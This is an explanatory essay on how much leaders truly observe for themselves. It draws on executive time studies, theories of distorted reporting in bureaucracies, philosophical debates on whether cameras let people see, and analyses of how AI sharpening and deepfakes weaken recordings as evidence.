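# Leaders' first-hand observation when AI produces and filters what they see

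## What leaders see for themselves and what reaches them through others

Heads of government, ministers, military commanders and chief executives never witness most of the places and events they make decisions about. They rely on briefings, meetings, telephone calls, written reports, photographs, video and dashboards. Leaders still often say that they have "seen for themselves", and the phrase carries weight because it implies that they learned the facts without relying on anyone else.

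Artificial intelligence (AI) has made that claim harder to assess. AI systems can now condense a thousand reports into one page, pick which of several hundred cameras a commander watches, retouch a photograph, or produce a video of an event that never took place. How much first-hand observation leaders lose as a result depends on how much they had before. Management researchers have studied this since the 1950s, mostly by recording how executives spend their days, and theorists of bureaucracy have studied what happens to a report as it passes up through an organisation.

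### One executive's morning

*Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work*, a 1970 paper by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, describes a morning in the life of "Mr. M.", a composite manager. At 8.20 the manager of the local manufacturing operation telephones to report that a fire in the plant overnight did $30,000 of damage and that the plant will be back in operation by the following Wednesday. Mr. M. then goes through seven pieces of mail. One is a complaint from the head of the Antwerp office that the treasurer will not release money for an anniversary celebration, and another is the month's financial statement, which he glances at. His assistant looks in to warn of trouble at a coming meeting, and Mr. M. rings the chairman of the board to repeat the warning. At 9.30 the treasurer gives his side of the Antwerp dispute, and Mr. M. writes to Antwerp that he cannot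 interfere. At 10.10 he goes for a walk. He passes the medical centre, stops in the plant to watch machines run, chats with workers, and is back at his desk by 10.41.

Nearly everything Mr. M. learned before his walk was testimony, meaning something another person says is so, whether spoken, written or recorded. The plant manager's call about a fire was testimony, as were the Antwerp letter and the treasurer's reply, the two accounts Mr. M. relied on to settle the dispute. The assistant's warning was testimony about what other people believed, and by nine o'clock Mr. M. had given testimony himself by passing it to the chairman. A financial statement is also testimony to its reader, though it looks more solid than a rumour, because other people decided what to count and how to add it up.

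First-hand observation means perceiving something with one's own senses while in its presence. Mr. M. did this for half an hour on a walk. Back in his office, he rang the controller, the company's head of accounting, and argued that the medical department did not need its new wing because it was not using the space it already had. Nobody had raised the point with him that morning, so he had learned something from the walk. But he had passed the rooms only once, and he inferred from seeing them empty then that they were generally unused. Space that is empty at a quarter past ten may fill after an accident or at a change of shift, and he could not tell from one glance how often that happened. Mintzberg's account does not mention him looking at the fire damage during the walk.

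A present-day Mr. M. would have two further kinds of evidence. The plant manager could connect him to a live camera. This would be mediated observation, which means perceiving something through a device or feed that may select or alter what it shows. The plant manager could also send a photograph or clip of the burnt section. This would be a recording, which is a stored image, video or sound from a device that was present at an event. Synthetic media are images, video or sound that AI has generated or substantially altered. On a screen, they can look exactly like a recording, even if no device was present at any event.

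Some cases are hard to classify without knowing what the leader is trying to learn. When the treasurer stood in the office, Mr. M. had first-hand observation of the treasurer, including his tone and any hesitation, but only the treasurer's word about the money for Antwerp. In a video call, the leader has mediated observation of the caller, but whatever the caller reports about the fire is testimony. A dashboard can show mediated observation and testimony side by side in the same typeface. A number fed straight from a meter gives the leader mediated observation of whatever the meter measures, while a number that a supervisor types in at the end of a shift is testimony.

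### Selection, alteration and fabrication

Suppose the plant manager wanted the fire to sound less serious than it was. He could report the true cost and reopening date but leave out that the alarms had failed. This is selection, which means informing or misleading by choosing which true items to show. He could also report the engineer's $80,000 estimate as $30,000, or shorten "Wednesday, if the part arrives" to "Wednesday". This is alteration, which means changing the content of a genuine item before it reaches the leader. Or he could describe a repair crew at work when he had not called one. This is fabrication, which means presenting as real something that did not happen or does not exist.

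A leader can catch a fabrication by going to look for the repair crew, or by sending somebody. Someone can catch an alteration by comparing the report with the engineer's original estimate. Selection is harder to catch, because a leader who checks every sentence will find them all true. To notice the omission, the leader needs some idea of what else the report could have contained.

Selection is also the only one of these that an organisation cannot do without. The five chief executives whom Mintzberg observed received 659 pieces of mail between them in five working weeks. They skimmed 31% of it, read 63% and studied 6%. Other people had already chosen what to send them, and the executives then chose what to take in. A subordinate who keeps trivial matters from the boss does much the same thing as one who keeps back unwelcome matters, and may not always know which of the two they are doing.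 Software now does some of this work, and AI even writes intelligence reports, but private secretaries have always been able to filter what leaders see.

### How much of the working week is first-hand

*How CEOs Manage Time*, by Porter and Nohria of Harvard Business School, presents one of the most detailed records of executives' time. From 2006 onwards, the study tracked 27 chief executives, 25 men and two women, whose companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. Each executive's assistant coded the executive's time in 15-minute units, 24 hours a day and seven days a week for 13 weeks, and regularly checked the coding with the executive. The records cover nearly 60,000 hours.

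The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings, about 37 a week. Face-to-face contact took 61% of their work time, electronic communication 24%, and the telephone and written correspondence the remaining 15%. Porter and Nohria regard face-to-face contact as the best way for a chief executive to learn what is really going on, and by these numbers executives might seem to get plenty of direct evidence.

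The executives spent about 70% of their time with people inside the company, mostly other leaders. Of that internal time, 46% went to the senior managers immediately below them and 32% to the next hundred or so leaders. Lower-level managers got 14%, and rank-and-file employees got about 6%, or a little over two and a half hours a week. Customers got 3% of the executives' total work time, or just under two hours a week, which was less than consultants got. Most of the executives were dismayed to learn how little time they spent with customers.

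In a meeting, an executive's first-hand observation is mostly of a senior colleague. What the colleague says about a factory in another country is testimony, and often the colleague heard it from somebody else. Porter and Nohria warn that chief executives face "a real risk of operating in a bubble", and they recommend time with front-line staff, unscheduled visits and customer meetings as a remedy. The executives they studied had limited room for this because, on average, 75% of their time was scheduled in advance. Advance scheduling also gives the people they meet time to prepare and, in the extreme case, to stage a visit.

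All 27 had attended a workshop for new chief executives that Porter and Nohria run, according to BloombergQuint's *CEOs have to go to lots of meetings*. They were therefore newly appointed heads of large companies who were willing to let an assistant log their activities, and such volunteers may be more careful with their time than most. A larger problem here is that the codes for meetings and contacts record whom an executive was with, but not whether the executive saw something directly or heard about it.

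Mintzberg's older study comes closer to doing so, because he sat in the room and wrote down the purpose of each contact. He spent a week with each of five American chief executives, who ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a consumer goods manufacturer, a school system and a technology company. Scheduled meetings took about 120 of the 202 working hours, unscheduled meetings 20, desk work 44 and phone calls 13. Meetings filled roughly 69% of the time, close to the 72% that Porter and Nohria found decades later in much larger organisations.

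Mintzberg's five executives spent 3% of their time on what he called tours, making 29 of them in five weeks at about eleven minutes each. This overstates their first-hand observation, because a tour could be a chance meeting in a corridor or a walk to deliver a message. When Mintzberg classified contacts by purpose, walks with no specific aim beyond watching activity or greeting people took about 1% of the time in verbal contact, or an hour or two across all five weeks. That figure understates deliberate looking, because he recoded a walk as "giving information" if an executive set out to look around but ended up passing on information. Executives also notice things on the way to meetings. Deliberate looking probably took between 1% and 3% of their time.

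Five managers is a small sample, but Mintzberg argued that this matters less for working out what kinds of activity a job contains than for comparing one manager with another. *Mintzberg was Right!* repeated his study with four other top managers, for a week each, and found support for his results in all important dimensions.

Researchers have also used the method in government. *A Day in the Life of a Chief Executive* applies it to six chief executives in the New Zealand public service and sorts their time under the same headings of scheduled and unscheduled meetings, desk work, telephone calls and mail. Officials at this level are among the people who brief ministers, so a prime minister is at least one step further than they are from a hospital ward or a border post, and is responsible for more of them. Mr. M. could walk to his plant in a few minutes, but no head of government can see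 an economy first-hand that way.

### Personal and written sources

A second line of research concerns how executives get information about the world outside the organisation, which management scholars call environmental scanning. In field research in the 1960s, Francis Aguilar distinguished several modes of scanning, from idle noticing to deliberate search. *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning* (Choo, 2001) reviewed the studies that followed and concluded that managers use a wide range of sources but prefer personal ones to formal, impersonal ones, especially for news about fast-moving markets.

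Executives rely more on personal sources when they feel less certain. *Chief executive scanning, environmental characteristics, and company performance* (Daft, Sormunen and Parks, 1988) reports interviews with the chief executives of 50 manufacturing companies about six sectors of their environment, including customers, competitors, technology and regulation. Executives who reported high uncertainty about a sector also reported scanning it more often and relying more on personal sources. *Strategic Uncertainty And Environmental Scanning Behaviors Among CEOs In Ghana* (Agyapong, Amanor and Muntaka, 2012) reports the same pattern among 59 chief executives across several industries, but it also cites work from 1989 in which managers used both personal and written sources less often when conditions were changing unpredictably.

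A "personal" source in this literature is a person talking, so these results don't show that executives go and look for themselves when it matters. As Agyapong and colleagues describe it, personal sources are face-to-face contact and the telephone, and written sources are documents such as reports, memos, income statements and newspapers. When a chief executive worried about a competitor rings a trusted supplier, the researchers count the supplier as a personal source, but the executive has received testimony. Choo does include "a chance observation of an angry customer" among the forms of scanning, and that would be first-hand, but he places it alongside casual conversation at the lunch table.

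Executives sensibly prefer personal sources because a person, unlike a memo, can answer questions. Agyapong and colleagues report the argument that feedback from personal sources helps an executive understand a situation when uncertainty is high. But the preference also means that leaders rely most on the word of particular people when they know least and so have the least to check it against.

### Bad news in a chain of reports

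Most testimony that reaches the top of a large organisation has passed through several people, and a small bias in each of them can add up to a large one. Suppose a ministry receives 100 reports from the field, of which 30 are bad news. That 30% is the ground truth, the actual state of affairs that a report could be checked against. The reports pass through four layers of officials on their way to the minister. None of the officials lies, but each layer passes on all the good news and only 80% of the bad.

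The first layer forwards all 70 good reports and 24 of the 30 bad ones, so bad news makes up 24 in 94, or about 26%. Each later layer also forwards all the good reports and 80% of the bad ones it receives. In general, if *b* is the share of bad news in the field, *r* the rate at which each layer passes bad news relative to good, and *n* the number of layers, the share at the top is *b r*ⁿ / (1 − *b* + *b r*ⁿ). With *b* = 0.3, *r* = 0.8 and *n* = 4, bad news makes up about 15% of what the minister sees, half its share in the field.

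The table shows the same reports as they move up through the layers. The last column shows a different fault, in which each layer forwards every report and rewrites one bad report in five as a good one.

| Layers passed | Bad reports left | Bad share if layers withhold | Bad share if layers rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 24 | 26% | 24% |
| 2 | 19 | 22% | 19% |
| 3 | 15 | 18% | 15% |
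| 4 | 12 | 15% | 12% |

In this toy case, a minister who knew that the field had filed 100 reports could spot the withholding, because only 82 arrive. Real chains don't offer this clue, because each layer exists partly to reduce the number of reports. If every layer also dropped nine in ten of the good reports and kept the same bias against bad reports relative to good ones, the minister would still see 15% bad news and would not find the missing reports odd.

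The minister also cannot simply adjust for optimism, because the right adjustment depends on *r*. Someone who knew that *r* was 0.8 could work backwards from the reported 15% to the actual 30%, but a guess of 0.9 would give 21% and a guess of 0.7 would give 42%. Removing layers does help. With two layers instead of four, the minister would see 22% bad news, about as much as if all four layers had halved their bias.

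The calculation assumes that every layer distorts information in the same direction and that nobody corrects for the layer below. The economist Anthony Downs gave reasons to expect something similar in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). In his theory, officials act at least partly in their own interests, including their interest in promotion, which depends on their superiors. He proposed that they inevitably distort what they pass upwards, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate with each level rather than cancel out. People at the top may then get a picture that is too optimistic and that "unduly reflects their own preconceptions and policy desires".

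The second half of that prediction complicates the arithmetic, because officials may readily pass bad news about a programme up to a minister who already believes it is failing. In the formula, *r* would then rise above 1 for that subject, and the minister would be too gloomy about it.

Downs offered hypotheses without data, and he meant them for what he called bureaus, large organisations whose output no outside market evaluates. Government departments and armies fit that description, but a company as a whole does not. Its chief executive will eventually see the revenue, however optimistic the sales division's reports are. Heads of government often have no comparable figure, or get one only at an election.

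Evidence on whether managers hold things back is more mixed than the theory. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) compares two opposing predictions. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz predict that middle managers pass more upwards when they have more superiors, because a manager who knows that others will recheck a doubtful proposal can let it through rather than risk rejecting a good one. The opposite prediction comes from organisational psychology. Managers with many superiors may keep quiet because they fear a bad evaluation or feel that they have no control over what happens to an idea once they pass it on. This effect would reinforce itself, since a manager who expects the next superior to hold an idea back has less reason to send it.

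Reitzig and Maciejovsky examined about 10,000 assessments of proposals for new products and processes in one large consumer goods company. In some cases, middle managers passed fewer proposals upwards when the hierarchy around them was steeper. Reitzig and Maciejovsky then ran a laboratory study to separate the causes. People became much less willing to pass ideas upwards when they believed they had little control over the outcome, while fear of negative feedback played only a minor part.

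This supports the general shape of the chain, though it does not supply a value for *r*. The managers were judging ideas, and passing on an idea that is then dropped does the messenger little harm. Fear may well matter more when people have to report that their own project has failed. Reitzig and Maciejovsky review earlier studies that found people particularly reluctant to give superiors negative information. But if futility is also a large part of the problem, a leader who promises not to punish people for bad news has solved only some of it. People lower down would also need to see that something happens when they speak up. Stockfisch, who wrote on American defence management for the Rand Corporation, started from the similar view that the quality of the information would not improve until the department recognised how it depended on the incentives of the people producing it.

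Downs's remedy was duplication. He thought people at the top needed redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle of a hierarchy to find out how much the official channel distorted information, even though these look wasteful. Such a channel helps to the extent that it is an independent channel, meaning a route to information that the source being checked neither controls nor shapes. The minister in the example could ask for fifty field reports, drawn at random before any official had handled them. About fifteen should be bad news, compared with seven or eight in fifty reports from the normal chain, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The minister would learn very little from the comparison if their own deputies drew the fifty reports.

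## Whether watching a live feed counts as seeing

A leader who distrusts a chain of reports can ask for a live feed, which seems to bypass the officials in between. A minister who has watched a flooded town on a screen may feel entitled to say they saw the flood, although the observation was mediated rather than first-hand because the minister was not in the town. Philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters, and some think a person can literally see things through a camera.

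### Walton's dependence test

The best-known defence of this idea is the philosopher Kendall Walton's *Transparent Pictures* (1984). Walton argued that photographs are "transparent", meaning that we see through them to the things in front of the camera, much as we see through a telescope. He meant this literally, so on his view someone looking at an old family photograph actually sees their dead relatives.

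Cohen and Meskin, in *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, set out his reasons before arguing against him. If an ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, the photograph would have looked different. A careful portrait might also have looked different, but only because the painter noticed the smile and decided to paint it. A painter who wrongly believed the ancestor was smiling would have painted a smile anyway, whereas the photograph records the face whatever the photographer believes. The dependence test therefore requires what a picture shows to depend on the scene, but not through the maker's beliefs about it.

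Walton added that when people misread a photograph, it is usually because two things look alike, as when a viewer takes a wolf for a dog. People make other kinds of mistake with words. Someone listening to a spoken report may mistake "fifteen" for "fifty", although the quantities are not close.

One of the main objections to Walton, raised by the philosophers Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll, is that in ordinary seeing we learn roughly where an object is in relation to ourselves, but we don't learn this from a photograph. Walton replied that someone who sees a carnation through a long series of mirrors at unknown angles has no idea where the flower is but surely sees it. Cohen and Meskin therefore proposed that the viewer need not know where the object is, as long as the process is generally a reliable source of that information. They argue that mirrors meet this condition and that photographs,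 film and video do not.

Moon (2018), in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, rejects the location requirement and argues that timing matters more. If a person saw everything a minute late, they would see an approaching car only after it had hit them. Someone watching a surveillance monitor may not know where the room on the screen is, but may still have time to find out.

Moon seems right about the ordinary meaning of "see", but the location objection still matters in practice. A minister who watches a street burning has to know which street it is before sending help. If the minister learns this from a caption somebody typed, they have observed the fire through the feed but are relying on testimony for its location.

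### Knowledge at a distance

In August 1994, the engineer and artist Ken Goldberg and his colleagues were testing a web page that let strangers use a robot arm and a camera to dig for buried objects in a sandbox. One visitor emailed to say he did not believe it was real because the site would be easy to fake, and Goldberg conceded the point. Goldberg writes in *Telerobotics and Telepistemology Bibliography* that he coined the word "telepistemology" in 1996 for the study of how distance affects knowledge and belief. His *The Robot in the Garden* (2000) collects essays on the subject by philosophers, artists and engineers.

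Several of the essays discuss the Telegarden, a small garden in a museum in Linz, Austria, where internet users could plant and water seeds with a robot arm. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether someone who sees a sprouted marigold on the website knows that it has sprouted. Goldman thinks a true belief counts as knowledge, rather than a lucky guess, only if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs, and a camera can be part of such a process.

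Even when a camera works, a person who happens upon its real feed among many fakes may not know what they seem to see. Goldman describes a similar case, in which a parent picks a thermometer from a cabinet and correctly reads that a child's temperature is normal. Every other thermometer in the cabinet is stuck at 98.6°F. Goldman denies that the parent knows the child is well, because the parent could easily have picked a broken one. He leaves open whether internet feeds could ever give knowledge when so many are deceptive.

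On this view, what a leader knows depends partly on what else could have reached the screen. Suppose two commanders watch the same genuine clip. One commander's staff accept video only from the army's own drones, while the other's forward whatever is circulating online. Only the first commander can reasonably claim to know what happened. Goldman also considers whether the standard for knowledge rises with the stakes, so that a casual visitor to the Telegarden might know about the marigold on evidence that would not be enough for someone with more to lose.

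Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher in Goldberg's collection, worried that viewers can only infer what a distant place is like from what is on the screen, even with a larger and richer picture. He thought their doubt about whether it is real fades when they can act on distant objects and get an immediate response, as surgeons do when they operate through a camera and long instruments. But he thought remote viewers would still lack any sense of physical risk and of being among other people. He mentioned an art project that let internet users burn or puncture what it presented as real $100 bills, after warning them that this was a crime. When the project asked them afterwards, almost none believed that the bill and the experiment had been real.

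Dreyfus mostly explains what makes people stop doubting, not what makes them right. The critic Thomas Campanella notes in the same book that a skilled programmer could fake the response to a viewer's controls. Goldman's approach is more useful to a leader, because somebody can check how often a particular kind of feed has been wrong. But Dreyfus was right that a better picture does not remove the need for inference, and this matters more now that AI can sharpen a picture without any new information from the scene.

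*To Lie and to Act* (Manovich, 1995) contrasts Potemkin's villages, an example of images that deceive, with telepresence, the use of live images to act on a distant place. In what Manovich calls a "historical myth", Catherine the Great toured Russia to observe first-hand how peasants lived, and her minister Potemkin put up pretty facades along her route. She never left her carriage, so she went home believing that the peasants were prosperous. A missile with a camera can fly close enough for its operator to tell a target from a decoy, whereas Catherine, on the road, was too far away to tell the facades from real houses.

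People can act on very little information. Manovich notes that a radar image records an object's position but not its shape or colour, and that the position is enough to destroy it. A commander's feed can therefore be good enough to hit an object but too poor to identify it.

### Six views of a factory yard

Suppose a lorry backs into a factory yard and a worker falls down behind it. The dependence test gives different results for different ways of watching.

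A viewer at a **window** sees the lorry arrive as it happens, along with any change in the light or weather. No software supplies any part of the view. If the lorry hides the worker, the viewer can move along the window to look behind it.

The image in a **telescope** depends on the scene in the same way, but it covers a much smaller area, so a viewer who has pointed the telescope at the gate will miss the fall. The lens may add glare or coloured fringes, but these do not look like lorries or people.

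A security camera already estimates some of what it shows. Most colour cameras measure only one of three primary colours at each point on the sensor and calculate the other two from neighbouring points. To save bandwidth, compression software then sends a complete picture only occasionally. In between, it sends just the changes and discards small differences. The lorry and the fall would appear on the screen, but a slight movement of the worker's hand might not.

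On a drone feed in a command room, the lorry would appear after a short delay, and the worker might be a few bright dots in an infrared image. The fall would be visible only if the operator were pointing the camera at that side of the lorry. Software steadies the picture and may fill gaps in the signal with earlier video. It may also draw a box around the lorry and label it "vehicle", the same label it would give a bus full of people. The feed may include map coordinates, but these don't settle the location objection, because they come from the drone's navigation system and can be wrong when the picture is right.

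The fifth case is a **video call** from the yard manager, with AI sharpening and live translation. Suppose a weak connection delivers a picture of 320 by 180 pixels, and the software enlarges it to 1,280 by 720. It then displays sixteen pixels for each one it received. Developers commonly train such software on sharp pictures paired with degraded copies, so that it learns what kind of detail usually goes with a particular blur and adds detail of that kind.

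Many different scenes can produce the same blur. When two scenes send the same signal to the sharpening software, the screen will show the same image for both, however good the software is. For example, if a 3 and an 8 on the pressure gauge behind the manager blur into identical pixels, the software may draw a crisp 8 for both.

Sharpening software can sometimes recover real detail by combining successive frames of a video, which capture slightly different points in the scene. When the software guesses at detail instead, its guesses may still usually be right, in which case Goldman's test and Walton's can give different answers. A program that nearly always draws eyelashes correctly may be a reliable source of beliefs about eyelashes, even if the lashes on the screen do not depend on the caller's. Such a program is most likely to make mistakes about things that were rare in its training pictures,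 and leaders often ask for a feed because something unusual has happened.

AI sharpening also exposes a gap in Walton's test. The training pictures have the same effect as the painter's beliefs, because they supply digits and faces as they usually look. Yet the crisp 8 might seem to pass, since no person's beliefs come between the gauge and the screen. For AI-processed video, the test has to be whether a detail depends on this particular scene or on what similar scenes tend to look like.

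Other features of the call can make the image depend even less on the manager's actual appearance. Some software redraws a caller's eyes so that they appear to look into the camera, so a manager reading from a script would look much like one speaking freely. Some systems send a single picture of the face and then only measurements of its movements, which the receiving software uses to redraw the face. If the manager turned pale, the leader would not see it unless the system measured colour.

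The translation would normally change if the manager said something different, but it might leave out a hesitation or turn "fifteen" into "fifty". The system may also need the end of a sentence before it can translate the beginning, so the leader may hear words that no longer match the manager's facial expression.

The last case is a **3D model** of the plant drawn from sensor data. If a tank heated up or a valve closed, the model would change, provided a working sensor measured it. The lorry might appear as a weight on a weighbridge. The fallen worker would not appear unless a sensor detected people. The walls, pipes and daylight come from design drawings and graphics software. If a sensor fails, the program may keep displaying its last reading or estimate a new one from nearby sensors.

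In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton discusses an objection from the philosopher Edwin Martin. Earthquakes cause the lines on a seismogram as mechanically as a face causes a photograph, yet nobody sees an earthquake through a seismogram. Walton's point about mistakes suggests one way to explain the difference. If an engineer swaps the labels of two sensors, the model will show the wrong tank heating up, however different the tanks look. In this respect, the model is more like a set of seismograms arranged in the shape of a factory. *On virtual transparency* similarly concludes that virtual reality as a medium is not transparent, though it allows that particular uses may be.

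### What "live" and "direct" each require

A feed is live if what appears on the screen depends on the scene as it is now, with a delay too short to affect the decision. A detail on the screen is direct if it depends on the scene and software has not filled it in. An unretouched photograph from last week is direct but not live. The video call is live, but the digit on the gauge is not direct. Television has combined live footage with details that are not direct since the 1990s, when, as Manovich describes, an Israeli company offered to insert computer-drawn advertisements into live sports broadcasts so that they appeared to be on the playing field.

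To claim that a feed is live, a viewer needs to know the delay and have some reason to think that the video is not a replay. A clock in the corner is weak evidence, because software can display any time. Campanella, who watched African water holes by webcam from Hong Kong, suggested that the sun was the most reliable check, since daylight in the picture should match the local time. A replay from the same hour on another day would pass that check, so an unpredictable request is a better test. If a leader picks one of eight actions at random and asks someone on camera to perform it, an old recording has a one in eight chance of matching, and three such requests reduce this to one in 512. Software that generates video during the call could show all three actions, so this test does not rule out a fake caller.

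To claim to have seen a detail directly, a viewer needs to know what the camera captured and what each later step could have added. That includes the resolution of the picture that arrived, whether sharpening or eye correction was on, and how the software fills gaps. The simplest check is to compare the enhanced feed with the unprocessed one. If nobody can read a gauge in the unprocessed feed, the leader has not read it in the enhanced one either. Few leaders could confirm the settings themselves, so most would have to take a technician's word that a feed was unprocessed.

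## What recordings prove once they can be made at will

Unlike a glimpse of a live feed, a recording is something a leader can replay and have someone else check. For most of the past century, recordings were also hard to fake well, so a minister who had a video of a collapsed bridge could usually trust that the bridge had collapsed. Today, anyone can generate such a video from a written description. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely shows a real person or event and is made to deceive. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much genuine recordings still prove now that deepfakes exist.

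### How fakes weaken genuine videos

The philosopher Don Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, starts from the fact that people cannot be present at most of the events they need to know about. Video is often the next best thing. He then uses a definition of information that comes from the study of signals. A video *R* carries the information that an event *S* happened if the video is more likely to exist when *S* happened than when it did not:

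P(*R* | *S*) > P(*R* | not-*S*)

How strongly a video supports a claim depends on how much more likely the video is to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. A video can therefore be good evidence even if it was unlikely to exist either way. If a hidden camera catches only 2% of the bribes at a border post, and somebody fakes a video of a bribe for one in 5,000 honest transactions, such a video is 100 times as likely to exist for a bribe as for an honest transaction.

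Fallis's next premise is that deepfake technology raises P(*R* | not-*S*), the chance that a video of an event exists if the event never happened. He concludes that videos now carry less information than they did. This includes genuine videos, because a viewer who cannot tell them from fakes has to treat both alike.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the army's units shelled a village, and a 90% chance that a video would reach headquarters if it did. In 1,000 such cases, the unit would have shelled the village in 100, and 90 of those would produce a video. If false videos turn up in 1% of the other 900 cases, there will be nine. A commander who receives a video can be about 91% confident that the shelling happened, since 90 of the 99 videos are genuine. If false videos turn up in 30% of the other cases, there will be 270, and the commander can be only 25% confident,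 since 90 of the 360 videos are genuine.

| Chance of a video if nothing happened | How many times likelier the video is if the event happened | Confidence after seeing the video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 99% |
| 1% | 90 | 91% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, the commander is back at 10% and has learned nothing.

Which row applies to the commander depends on how easy it is to fake a video, who would want a false video of this event, and whether they could get it to headquarters. The rate of false videos may therefore be far lower for the army's own drone footage than for clips circulating online. Fakes barely change what the commander can infer when no video arrives. With 1% false videos, the absence of a video lowers the chance of shelling from 10% to 1.1%, and with 30% it lowers it to 1.6%.

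In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that fakes reduce the information in videos but doubt that the threat is serious. They compare videos to animal signals. Some harmless milk snakes have the same stripes as venomous coral snakes, and the stripes keep predators away as long as the mimics don't become too common. Mimics can stay rare because sender and receiver want the same outcome, because faking is physically difficult or takes a lot of resources, or because other animals punish cheats.

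In 2022, one could still argue that viewers were protected by the difficulty of faking a video, because a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, plenty of good footage and considerable editing skill. That protection has largely gone. Shared interests and the threat of punishment can still deter a sender from faking a video, but how well they do so depends on the sender's relationship with the viewer. An official whose promotion depends on a finished project, for example, does not share the minister's interest in an accurate video of it.

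Their argument holds up better on how much harm different mistakes do. Insects may keep visiting flowers even when most are fakes without pollen, provided that a wasted trip does little harm and missing a real one does a lot. For the commander, a 25% chance of shelling would be ample reason to send a drone to look, but a poor reason to relieve the unit's officers of command.

### Recordings as a check on what officials say

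In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini focuses more on how recordings support testimony. She calls them an "epistemic backstop" because they help keep speakers honest and careful.

Sometimes a recording directly disproves what a speaker has said. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial in public. In 1974, a tape from the recording system he had secretly installed in the Oval Office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. His closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

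Rini thinks the indirect effect is more important. People who know that somebody may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it accurately, even if no recording ever appears. After President Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, but later admitted he had none. She argues that the episode made Comey more credible. Comey surely knew about Nixon's tapes, so he had given his account knowing a recording might contradict it.

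Both effects can occur inside a government. If a police chief tells a minister that officers fired only after a crowd attacked them, body-camera footage may show otherwise. More often, the chief will report more carefully because the cameras were running. In the earlier example of four layers of officials, halving each layer's bias through fear of contradiction would raise the share of bad news reaching the minister from about 15% to 22%, even if the minister never watched any footage.

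This effect depends on whether the minister would believe a recording. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody recorded an event, and a 90% chance that the minister would believe the recording over the official. An official who lies then has a 36% chance of exposure. If the possibility of deepfakes makes the minister believe recordings only half the time, the chance falls to 20%, even if nobody has faked anything. An official who would lose four times as much from exposure as they would gain from the lie should tell the truth in the first case, but can expect to gain from lying in the second.

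This is close to what Rini fears most. She expects public disputes over possible deepfakes to make people distrust recordings in general. That distrust also helps liars dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. People would then trust a recording, like a painting, only as much as they trust whoever made it. It would be one more piece of testimony and could no longer settle a dispute between other pieces.

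She also explains why a second recording may not help. In 2016, a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that none of the cameras present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing because nobody could have produced matching fakes so quickly. In the commander's case, with false videos at 30%, two independent videos would raise the commander's confidence from 25% to 50%, and three to 75%. If one person could have generated all three, that confidence should stay close to 25%.

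The backstop was always limited to what a camera or microphone could record, and Rini herself suggests that it may cover only public events. Much of what officials tell leaders concerns private conversations, intentions and estimates. A forecast of next year's harvest, for example, can't be checked against a video.

### The reply from the history of photography

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings never had the independence from people that Rini describes. He draws on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of instruments. Someone who reads a weighing scale need not trust any particular person, but does rely on the people who design, operate and maintain scales to do their jobs properly. Habgood-Coote says viewers of a photograph similarly rely on the practice of taking, editing and publishing photographs, and on people enforcing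 its rules.

He supports this with a history of fakes. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by its supporters, the Communards. He had taken separate photographs of the streets and of posed actors, then put Communards' heads on the actors' bodies. Some film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. Newspaper printers routinely altered photographs, and one magazine editor wrote that year that everybody faked.

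Journalists' standards then changed, although photographs were no harder to manipulate. By the late 1890s, American journalists had begun to present themselves as professionals who reported facts, and they turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers followed them. Altered news pictures still appeared in the 1920s and 1930s, but by then altering them was against the rules. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make an already imperfect practice less reliable. He argues that if deepfakes could make all video worthless as evidence, the earlier fakes should have done the same to photography.

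This is compatible with Fallis's argument, because Fallis describes what happens to viewers if false videos become more common, while Habgood-Coote describes what has kept them uncommon. But his history does not show that the same rules will work when faking takes seconds, since Appert needed actors and a good deal of skill. Parts of his case are also out of date. He stressed how unconvincing most deepfakes were in 2022, and he suggested that taking down free tools might reduce the number of realistic ones.

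In *Pyrite or Panic?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Gavin Wilde (2025) makes a related argument. He accepts that synthetic video has become easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but he favors better institutional safeguards over digital ones as the remedy. On this approach, people could rely on a video because a court, newspaper or inspectorate had checked it and would suffer if it proved false.

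### When the leader's own staff supply the footage

The rules against faking in newspapers worked partly because outsiders could catch offenders. Rival papers covered the same events, and some readers had been there. Inside a ministry, one deputy may control the staff who film a project, those who choose which clips to send up, and those who investigate complaints about faked clips. In that case the ministry may never catch anyone, even if its written rules are excellent.

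Most of the recordings in Rini's examples were outside the control of the people they embarrassed. When a senior Japanese finance official denied harassing a reporter in 2018, the recording that ended his career came from the reporter's phone. Nixon did control his tapes, and he gave up the damaging one only after a long legal fight.

Suppose an irrigation department sends its minister a video of a new pumping station at work. The department could always film the one station in 40 that runs properly, so such a video was never good evidence about the other 39. AI does not worsen this selection problem. But the department used to have great difficulty producing a video of a station it had never built. Now it can generate one, and its motive to do so is strongest when there is no station. In Fallis's terms, the chance of a false video is highest for the claims on which the department's reputation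 most depends.

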